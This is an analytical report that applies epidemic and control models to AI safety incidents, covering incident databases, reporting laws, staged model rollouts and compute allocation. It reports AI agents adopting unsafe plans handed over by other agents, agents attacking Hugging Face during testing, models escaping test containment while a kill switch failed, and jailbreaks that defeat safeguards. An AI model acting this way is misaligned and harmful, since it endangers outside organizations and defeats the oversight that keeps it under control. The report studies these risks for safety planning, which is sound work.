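Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab describe such episodes as an epidemic with three processes. In mutation, an agent on a legitimate task comes up with an unsafe plan by itself. In contagion, another agent receives the plan and follows it. In recovery, an affected agent returns to safe behavior, or someone isolates or resets it.

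Mutation can be very rare and still matter. If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing an unsafe plan, then 100,000 independent decisions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one. What happens next depends on the reproduction number, which in the simplest version of the model is

R₀ = d × q

Here d is the number of other sessions that an affected session passes its plan to before recovering, and q is the chance that a recipient adopts the plan.

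To study adoption, Wu and colleagues built 20 simulated office and technical tasks and ran each in three ways. The model received either a normal task, a direct request to do something harmful, or another agent's unfinished work that was already heading towards the same harm. These are the shares of runs in which the model carried out the harmful action:

| Model | Normal task | Direct request | Another agent's unsafe work |
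|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Comparing the first and last columns exaggerates the effect of exposure. The Qwen model did nearly as much harm when asked directly, so its 95 percent mostly reflects weak refusals. For the other three, inheriting unsafe work added 30 to 45 percentage points to the harm from a direct request. A developer who tests only whether a model refuses harmful requests could miss a good part of the risk.

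The experiment is small. Each model attempted each task once under each condition, and a model that did no harm in 20 normal tasks could still have a true harm rate of almost 14 percent. All of the unsafe work came from one Qwen model whose refusals had been weakened. Agents in the real world may write more or less persuasive messages.

Not every harmless run involved a recovery. When Wu and colleagues gave the DeepSeek model only the first part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in 60 runs, but it didn't complete any of those tasks safely either. It ran out of time in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

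The results are a rough guide to q for a single handover. For an outbreak to sustain itself, an affected session would have to reach more than 2.5 others if q were 0.4, but only slightly more than one if q were 0.95. Wu and colleagues didn't measure d or whether recipients would pass the plan on, and they didn't observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

Checks found that information could pass between seemingly separate test runs by default in one publicly available setup but not in another. No AI model took part in these checks, so they show that a path existed in the first setup but not that an agent would find or use it.

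*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates how harmful instructions spread through documents that users exchange. The instructions passed through chains of several handovers and, in larger settings, reached 60 to 80 percent of the assistants. This percentage is the final share reached, not a reproduction number.

### Recovery without immunity

Wu and colleagues assume that AI sessions gain no lasting immunity, unlike recovered people in the SIR model, because a session that has returned to safe behavior can go wrong again on the next exposure.

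Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, makes a similar assumption about a slower kind of contagion. When AI models train on text that other AI models wrote, the quality and variety of their output can decline. Their own output then enters the data from which later models learn. Wang treats collections of data and AI models as two populations that infect each other. A cleaned collection can take in new synthetic text, and a retrained model can learn from contaminated data again, so both go from recovered back to susceptible. The reproduction number is

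R₀ = √[β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M))]

β_D and β_M are the monthly rates at which data and models become contaminated. The γs are the rates at which people clean or retrain them, and the μs are the rates at which they go out of use. The square root appears because contamination takes two steps, from data to a model and back to data, to complete a cycle.

Wang's three scenarios give values of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63. These depend on rough assumptions, such as how many platforms filter out synthetic text, and nobody has measured the real value. Wang also trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on its own output and found that more synthetic text led to worse results. This supports one step in the process but doesn't establish the rates.

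Losing immunity does not change R₀, which describes the start of an outbreak, when nobody has recovered yet. But when R₀ is above 1, lost immunity means contamination can return in waves after a clean-up and then settle at a lasting level. A single clean-up is not enough unless something also brings the reproduction number below 1. A developer facing contagious incidents would have the same problem, and could not plan to relax restrictions once enough systems had already had the fault.

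### What β depends on

The rollout model treats β as fixed, but the evidence suggests that it depends heavily on how systems are connected. A chatbot whose users never see each other's conversations may have a β close to zero, apart from the spread caused by people copying attacks. The same AI model could have a high β when its agents write to a shared space. A developer can lower β by separating the agents without reducing access, so the rollout model omits a control that may have fewer drawbacks than u.

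Incidents can also spread faster than they are detected. Most of the agents on the internal board joined the attack within a day, but the security alert that led OpenAI to uncover it came eight days later, on 19 July. A feedback rule based on detected incidents would have responded after nearly every exposed agent had joined. OpenAI later paused some of its training. It says its existing monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running them on these tests.

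The Hugging Face case also shows a gap in the equation for the incident load, which has incidents spreading at the rate βux. That rate is zero when the public has no access. The research model behind most of the attack was never released, so its rollout share was zero throughout, but incidents still spread because the developer was running thousands of copies itself.

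## Incident reports as a measure of the incident rate

A feedback rule for AI access needs a measurement to respond to. In the rollout model, that could be the incident load, x, or the number of incidents per unit of use, κ. The closest public figures come from two databases that rely mainly on press reports.

### How the two databases count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is an open archive to which anyone can submit a report. Its editors follow the rules in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An incident must be a specific event involving harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Ten articles about the same crash count as ten reports of one incident.

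The AIID recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. These totals can still change because editors keep adding incidents from past years.

An incident can have one victim or thousands. The guide advises editors not to create a separate incident for every image or post in a campaign. In late 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began producing sexualized images of real people, by one estimate 6,700 an hour (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Under the AIID's rules, all of those images could count as one incident.

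The OECD's monitor is automated. A news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the AI-related ones into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The system adds articles to an event for only four days, so later coverage is likely to appear as a separate event.

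Stanford HAI's monthly figures for this monitor show a peak of 435 incidents in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326. At that average rate, the annual total would be about 3,900 incidents, nearly eleven times the AIID's total for 2025.

The running total on the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is larger because it includes hazards. It rose from about 14,783 in May 2026 to about 17,629 in mid-September, or roughly 22 a day. The hazards that month included a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies and a television interview with Anthropic's chief executive. Because the total counts public statements like these, it is a poor measure of harm.

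Even the incidents include duplicates. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

### Twice the reports, half the rate

Suppose an AI service handles 100 million conversations in its first year and 250 million in its second, while reports of harm double from 100 to 200. Here are two possible explanations, with invented numbers:

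| | Year 1 | Year 2, if the system got safer | Year 2, if it got more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 million | 250 million | 250 million |
| Incidents per million conversations | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents | 2,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Share that someone reports | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Reports | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The incident rate has halved under the first explanation and doubled under the second. Dividing reports by use doesn't show which explanation is right, because reports per million conversations fall from 1 to 0.8 in both. The developer also has to know what share of incidents people report, and whether that share has changed.

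Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the incident rate for chatbots and self-harm without relying on reports. They estimated that Americans had 4 million chatbot conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that the chatbot responded harmfully in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations therefore increased by two thirds, while their share of the total fell from 60 to 33 percent.

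Those figures depend heavily on data from one company, OpenAI. It had reported that 0.15 percent of its users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and had published the shares of good and bad responses its models gave in "challenging" conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both sets of figures to all chatbots. The level of 60 percent is probably too high, since ordinary conversations should be easier to handle than challenging ones. The direction of change is more believable but still uncertain. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates, their simulation gave a 59 percent chance that use had risen while harm per conversation fell, and a 10 percent chance that both had risen. The remaining runs were inconclusive.

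### What else moves the count

Press attention changes the share of incidents that reach a database. Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that the rise in recorded incidents partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that individual incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, in which case the count would understate any growth in harm.

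Media attention also shifts between subjects. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others decline. If a developer's system mostly causes a kind of harm that is getting less coverage, its incident count could fall even though the system causes harm as often as before.

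The OECD tries to correct for media attention by dividing incidents by all AI-related news events. The monitor's page describes the resulting share as falling, while OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* describes it as stable. Neither result measures safety per use. If journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices, incidents would become a smaller share of AI news even if the systems were just as dangerous.

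The counting rules also change. In November 2024 the OECD replaced its classification software with language models and began reclassifying past events. The October 2026 version of the AIID's guide clarifies that editors may record both a whole campaign and a single notable event within it, so one campaign can add two incidents to the total.

Many incidents never enter either database. Atherton and McGregor expect the AIID to miss harms inside private organizations and to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies and English-language news. They warn against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents in the AIID since 2023 involve an unknown developer, so even a recorded incident may be of little use to a particular developer.

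### A test against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where press-based counts can be compared with a fuller record, because California requires collision reports. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents from 2019 to early 2025.

The AIID recorded at most 4 incidents in any month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing the AIID to lag by two months raised it only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. A feedback rule that adjusted access each month based on the AIID's count would have been responding mostly to noise.

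Part of the mismatch comes from scope, because the AIID's series includes incidents outside California and incidents involving Teslas supervised by a human driver. But Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into phases, such as "rapid expansion", and the two records agreed in only 15 percent of months, where about 10 percent would be expected by chance.

The researchers had more success reading the incident reports themselves. They could tell from the reports when the company Cruise entered and left the California market, which changed the number of cars on the road. They also had the official record, so this was not a blind test. Both events were changes in use, which a developer already knows about for its own product.

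### Reports that arrive late

The self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to appear in a report, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. A scam video is public from the start, whereas other harms may become public only through a lawsuit or an investigation. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) adds that a report can take days, weeks or months to enter a database.

Reporting delays are especially misleading during a rollout because use is growing. Suppose use grows by 10 percent a month and every report arrives 170 days late. Today's reports then describe incidents from a time when use was 59 percent of its present level. A developer who divides them by today's use will underestimate the incident rate by about 41 percent. If use grows faster, the underestimate is larger and the system seems safer.

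### Why epidemiologists can cross-check

Health officials had similar problems with COVID-19 case counts, which depended on how many people got tested. But they could also track hospital admissions and deaths, which came later than positive tests, in a roughly known order, and didn't depend on how many healthy-looking people took a test. If case counts doubled only because testing had doubled, admissions would stay about the same, but if infections had doubled, admissions would rise, and then deaths.

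None of these signals was perfect. Full hospitals could limit admissions, and as treatment improved, the same number of infections led to fewer deaths. But the signals' errors had different causes, so a rise in all three was hard to explain as an artifact.

Stanford HAI notes that the AIID and the OECD monitor both show a sharp increase in incidents. Because both depend on news coverage, their agreement is weaker evidence of a rising incident rate than agreement between independent sources would be. A surge in press interest would raise both counts, much as a testing campaign across two neighboring towns would raise case numbers in both.

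This problem affects surveys less. In a survey Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8 percent of organizations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent. Incidents may have become more frequent at the organizations that have them, but not more widespread. But the survey has no figures on how much each organization used AI, and managers can report only what they noticed.

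*Underwriting the Agent Economy* builds one index from the AIID, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, American reports of child exploitation, and notices to online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. It finds that incidents have fallen relative to use. Some notices may be duplicates, but according to the paper this makes the result conservative, because duplicates inflate the number of incidents. That is true only if the share of duplicates grew over time, because a constant share would raise the whole series without changing its trend.

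The number of banned accounts that a company discloses can also rise because its safeguards have improved, since a company that invests in detection finds and bans more abusive accounts. More testing likewise raised epidemiologists' case counts, but they could also check hospital admissions, which depended less on how many people were tested.

### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reporting would make the data less dependent on the press. Mengesha and colleagues describe which developers and events the main laws cover. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), published by the payments trade publication The Paypers, gives the American reporting deadlines, and *Scheming in the wild* gives the European ones.

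| Law | Who must report | Which events | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days |

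The two American laws will cover only a small part of what the databases record. A deepfake scam or a court filing with invented citations would rarely qualify. EU law covers a wider range of systems, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that its definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

The deadlines limit only part of the delay, because a developer can't report an incident before discovering it. If an incident took eight days to discover, as the Hugging Face attack did, the report would be due on day 11 under a 72-hour deadline and on day 23 under a 15-day deadline.

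Outsiders may learn little from these reports. Reports in the EU go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine them or share them with the public. Mengesha and colleagues find no public disclosure requirement in the American laws. A regulator could base a feedback rule on confidential reports, but independent researchers could not check whether the rule was working.

Mengesha and colleagues don't describe any duty in these laws to report how much people use a system. The EU requires some providers to collect and analyze data on their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyze it. A regulator could therefore receive twice as many reports in 2028 as in 2027 and have the same difficulty interpreting them as the reader of the table above. New laws also raise the share of incidents that companies report, so reports will probably increase in 2027 even if AI systems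 become no more dangerous.

The reports should be better at explaining causes. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. A draft of the EU's code of practice committed companies to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident and an analysis of its root cause. Such details would help investigators tell whether one incident triggered another or both came from the same flaw.

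### Data that would make the rate estimable

To estimate κ, a developer needs to know how much a system was used in each period, measured in a unit that suits the harm. Conversations might be a suitable unit for bad advice, but use of an agent that works for hours on one request should be measured in actions or hours. Separate usage figures for each version of a system would be better still, since Atherton and McGregor caution that a product can change substantially while keeping its name.

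The developer also needs two dates for each incident, when it occurred and when someone detected it. The gap between them shows how long incidents usually take to surface, so the developer can correct the most recent count. Suppose a developer knows of 30 incidents that occurred last month, and past records show that 60 percent are detected within a month. The best estimate is then 50 incidents. With 25 million conversations that month, the rate is 2 per million, compared with 1.2 from the uncorrected count. Measuring the incident load x requires a third date, when the harm stopped.

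This correction can't account for incidents that nobody detects. To find those, the developer would have to look for harm directly, for example by checking a random sample of conversations. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from providers for harms that are too private or diffuse for anyone to report.

Each record also needs a measure of severity, because the harm done by an incident, d, matters as much to the rollout rule as the number of incidents. Without it, ten billing errors would restrict access more than one death. A simple scale based on how many people were affected and how badly would prevent the worst of these mistakes.

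Developers already have most of the data on use and can match an incident to their own system logs, so they could run a feedback rule much sooner than a regulator who sees only incident reports. For the regulator to do the same, the law would have to require developers to report figures on use as well, as California already does for companies testing self-driving cars.

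## Frontier releases in 2026 and a hazard that changes

Even complete data on use and incidents describe only the systems running at the time. In the rollout model, κ, the number of incidents that use produces, is fixed or falls smoothly, and the developer can reduce access at any time. Several releases in 2026 tested both assumptions.

### One model always failed, the next always succeeded

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests hacking ability on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. Its hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to build and has no deliberately planted way in, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. These are the results for three OpenAI models, which the institute published in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026):

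| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's chief executive had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

The models had no human help, but the conditions were easier than in a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking requests. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The results therefore measure the models' ability, and a member of the public would get much less help with hacking from a released version.

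Another test found a smaller jump. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The two findings are compatible because breaking into a network takes many steps in a row, so steady progress on single steps can produce a sudden change in the danger. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and any failure ends it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the attack in 3 percent of attempts, but at 99 percent per step it completes 72 percent.

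A model can also change while keeping the same name. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be chance, but the newer version also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed.

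### How quickly incident data go out of date

Suppose people had used GPT-5.6 Sol 100 million times without one successful break-in of this kind. When no incidents occur in N uses, a planner can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/N, which here is 3 in 100 million. That limit would be correct for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the planner could not apply it to GPT-6 Astra, which can do things that its predecessor could not. Pooling the two models' records would hide the change.

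The new rate need not be higher, because safeguards change too. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, the old model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent of forbidden hacking requests, and the new one, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 percent. Combining these figures with Irregular's gives a very rough estimate of the net effect. With a single try, an attacker gets past the refusals and then succeeds about 6 percent of the time with the old model and 3 percent with the new one. If the attacker can rephrase the request twenty times, and each try is independent, the new model becomes the more dangerous of the two, with a success rate of 32 percent compared with 15 percent for the old one. OpenAI also monitors suspicious accounts more closely, which should stop some persistent attackers, but nobody could estimate how many from the old model's incidents.

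Epidemic planners had the same trouble with new variants of the coronavirus. Delta spread faster than the original strain, so earlier estimates of transmission were too low, and Omicron infected many people who had already recovered from an older variant. An AI developer is better off in one respect, because it chooses when to release a new model and can test it first, while health officials learned how contagious a variant was by watching it spread. Some knowledge also carries over from one model to the next, such as how quickly the company repairs faults, because it depends less on the model.

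Frequent new models reduce the benefit of a gradual rollout. In the earlier illustration of falling risk per use, access to one model grew from 0.11 to 0.51 in six months. If its successor starts at the original risk, access to the successor has to start at 0.11 again. Access to the latest model then averages 0.33 if a new one is released every six months, and 0.23 if one is released every three months. Users lose less if the developer keeps older models widely available.

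The pace of improvement appears to be rising. After eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio as 1.9 on a combined benchmark score, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4.

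Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns capability, so it doesn't show that κ is rising twice as fast, though it does mean that an incident record goes out of date sooner. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, the models are partly responsible for changes in the parameters that a planner would like to hold fixed.

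Slow reporting makes this worse. Anthropic gave partners Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and released its successor on 9 June. If an incident from the first week of partner access took 170 days to become public, the average for self-driving incidents, it would appear in late September, more than three months after the successor's release.

### The staged rollout of Claude Mythos

In April, Anthropic considered no existing safeguards sufficient for Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for securing important software. The AI vendor WaveSpeed quotes the company as saying it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to release models of the same class eventually.

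Anthropic's accounts of what followed, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), make it possible to list the stages:

| Date in 2026 | Who had access | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | About 50 partners | Safeguards too weak for wider use |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations, after security checks | Partners' results, and talks with industry and government |
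| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5; selected partners, through Mythos 5 | Tests of new safeguards |
| 12 June | Nobody, for Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | A US government order |
| 26 June | Some US organizations, for Mythos 5 | Government approval |
| 1 July | The public again, for Fable 5 | An added safeguard and the end of the order |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the 26 June group had around 100 organizations.

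Anthropic did not cite an incident count to justify any of these steps. The early partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, which is evidence of benefit. Anthropic chose the next group largely by how much damage an attack on them could do. For most of them, it estimated that an attack could affect more than 100 million people. This choice fits the rollout model's assumption that the first units of access are the most valuable.

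The model leaves out a benefit of giving defenders early access. When defenders use Mythos to repair their software, attackers have fewer flaws to exploit later, including with other companies' models. The number of unrepaired flaws is therefore another state variable, and early access for defenders reduces it. Anthropic expected in June that many other developers would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. But it said that checking and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck, so 10,000 discoveries may have led to far fewer repairs.

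The public release depended instead on tests of the model's safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards strong enough for general access and knew of no other developer that did. A week later it released Fable 5, the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), governments, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat these safeguards without finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

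By the 3/N rule, 3,000 hours without a success are still consistent with a rate as high as one success per 1,000 hours. Attackers can easily spend longer than that on a model with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic thinks someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, that jailbreak would give the public much of what the company meant to reserve for vetted partners.

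Anthropic therefore controlled which requests Fable 5 would answer as well as who could use it. It blocked many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through, and passed some blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says it started with very broad restrictions on biology, which it later narrowed, because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company still uses both controls. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for vetted organizations that is identical to the public Fable 5.2 except for its safeguards.

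### Cutting off hosted models

The June order showed how quickly a developer can withdraw a model that runs on servers it controls. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it shut everyone out that day. Public access to Fable 5 returned 19 days later. The control was reversible, but the company could not adjust it finely enough to exclude only foreign nationals.

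The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow, that much weaker models could produce the same results, and that recalling models for such reasons would stop nearly all new releases. It still supported a legal power to block unsafe models, as long as the process was transparent and based on technical facts.

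In the rollout model, Anthropic's point about weaker models is a claim about κ. If an attacker could do the same damage with another available model, restricting this one prevents little harm. The argument is persuasive for the method that Amazon found, but a different method might unlock abilities that only Fable 5 has. Anthropic added a safeguard that blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases, but it also makes the model refuse harmless programming requests more often.

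Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo what people have already done with it. An attacker who has found a flaw still knows about it after losing access, so some of the incident load remains even if the control is perfectly reversible.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). During the twelve days in between, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model. Now anyone with a copy can run it on their own computers, so an order like the one of 12 June could stop new downloads from official sites but not the use of existing copies.

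A developer that publishes weights also can't see how people use the model or what goes wrong, so it lacks the measurements that a feedback rule needs.

The illustration uses invented numbers. If κ is 20 instead of the expected 10, a developer that hosts its model at a rollout share of 0.505 loses 4.9 a month until it notices and cuts access. If the weights are public and everybody uses the model, the loss is 19.6 a month for as long as people keep using it. Ordinary users will switch when something better appears, but an attacker can keep an old copy that still works.

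Safeguards for such a model have to be built into it, because people who run it themselves can leave out any separate filter. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, while its predecessor had scored 33 percent. Removing the material therefore reversed only about a sixth of the increase from one model to the next.

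The permanence of downloaded models also has advantages. A hospital running one would not have lost access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did in June. For a model with little potential for harm, that reliability may matter more than the ability to recall the model.

### Harm before the first public user

Harm can also occur while the rollout share is zero, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could measure their full hacking ability. An untested model with weak safeguards may well produce more incidents per use than the version later released to the public.

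Other companies have had similar incidents. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which its models had got out of an isolated test environment. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta also disclosed a case in which a model reached real organizations during testing.

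Unusually, Anthropic's figures include both the number of incidents and the number of runs. This gives a rate of about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, but with only three incidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 6. The runs involved more than one model, so the average may not match the rate for any one of them.

To include such harm, the equation for the incident load needs a second control, w, for the developer's own use:

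dx/dt = κu + κ_w w + β(u + w)x − γx

Here κ_w is the number of incidents that internal use produces. Suppose incidents spread equally well inside and outside the company, w is 0.3, κ_w is 10, and the other numbers are those of the earlier example with spread. Before any public release, the load settles at about 3.5 active incidents. Even if internal use stopped on the day of release, the best plan would open access at about 0.31, compared with 0.40 for a system with no incidents. The earlier result that a new system should start with its widest access therefore depends on there being no incidents during development.

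OpenAI changed w in September. On the 20th, a research model gained limited outside access from a restricted training environment. 北京商报 reports that an alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers 3 minutes later. The kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the company's other public products kept running, so u didn't change.

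In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and says it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In the September case, nobody saw the alarm for 18 minutes, so even a working stop of that speed would have come after that delay.

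OpenAI had already held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI was concerned about unauthorized behavior and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The evidence again came from researchers' tests, before any customer had used the model.

### The argument over pausing

OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks in August. It explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and that its safeguards had to stay ahead of those risks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. A developer that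 pauses can lose ground because rivals may carry on, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own pause had hurt it competitively.

Anthropic saw no need for its own pause in August. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It also pointed to a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios noted that neither company was stopping development. Anthropic later paused nonessential training and moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work after its own test incidents, 北京商报 reports.

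METR, an outside reviewer, only partly accepted Anthropic's case. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI speeding up AI research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable to the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

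A threshold works as a feedback rule only if someone notices promptly when a model crosses it. METR published that review on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it assessed. At the pace METR estimates, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it would have made in about seven months at the old rate.

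## Gan's control model of frontier AI development

The rollout model is about how widely a company should open a system it already has. New models arrive every few months, so a planner may care more about how fast the company develops the next one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies the maximum principle to that choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which seems to be the published work closest to the reopening model. The paper considers one company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer.

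The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when an AI beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. They are the group's judgments, not measurements.

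### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

Let g be the share of compute that goes to capability research, s the share for safety research and i the share that serves customers, so that g + s + i = 1. The total amount of compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the company does. Capability F rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end:

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(gK)

Better models speed up research, so φ rises tenfold over the period. Progress scales with the square root of research compute, so halving that compute slows progress by only 29 percent. At full speed, the company gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. It takes 15 months to get halfway and three more to finish.

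Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × [½ + ½√(s/0.05)]

Here σ is the productivity of safety research, which is 0.086 a month in the baseline. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to safety compute, so quadrupling that compute makes knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast.

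### Danger per month and danger per step

Let η be the monthly hazard rate for this loss of control:

η = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Gan writes x for g and λ for η. The first term, h, is state hazard, which builds up each month that a model of a given capability exists. The second, k, is step hazard, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts every later hazard by 64 percent.

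Suppose a company crosses a tenth of the capability range, where h is 0.02 and k is 0.3. If it takes two months, it incurs a state hazard of 0.04 and a step hazard of 0.03. If it takes four months, the state hazard rises by 0.04 and the step hazard stays the same. But the two extra months of ordinary safety research also cut all later hazard by about 16 percent, so going slowly lowers total hazard if the later hazard would otherwise be more than about 0.25.

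Adding up η over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.386.

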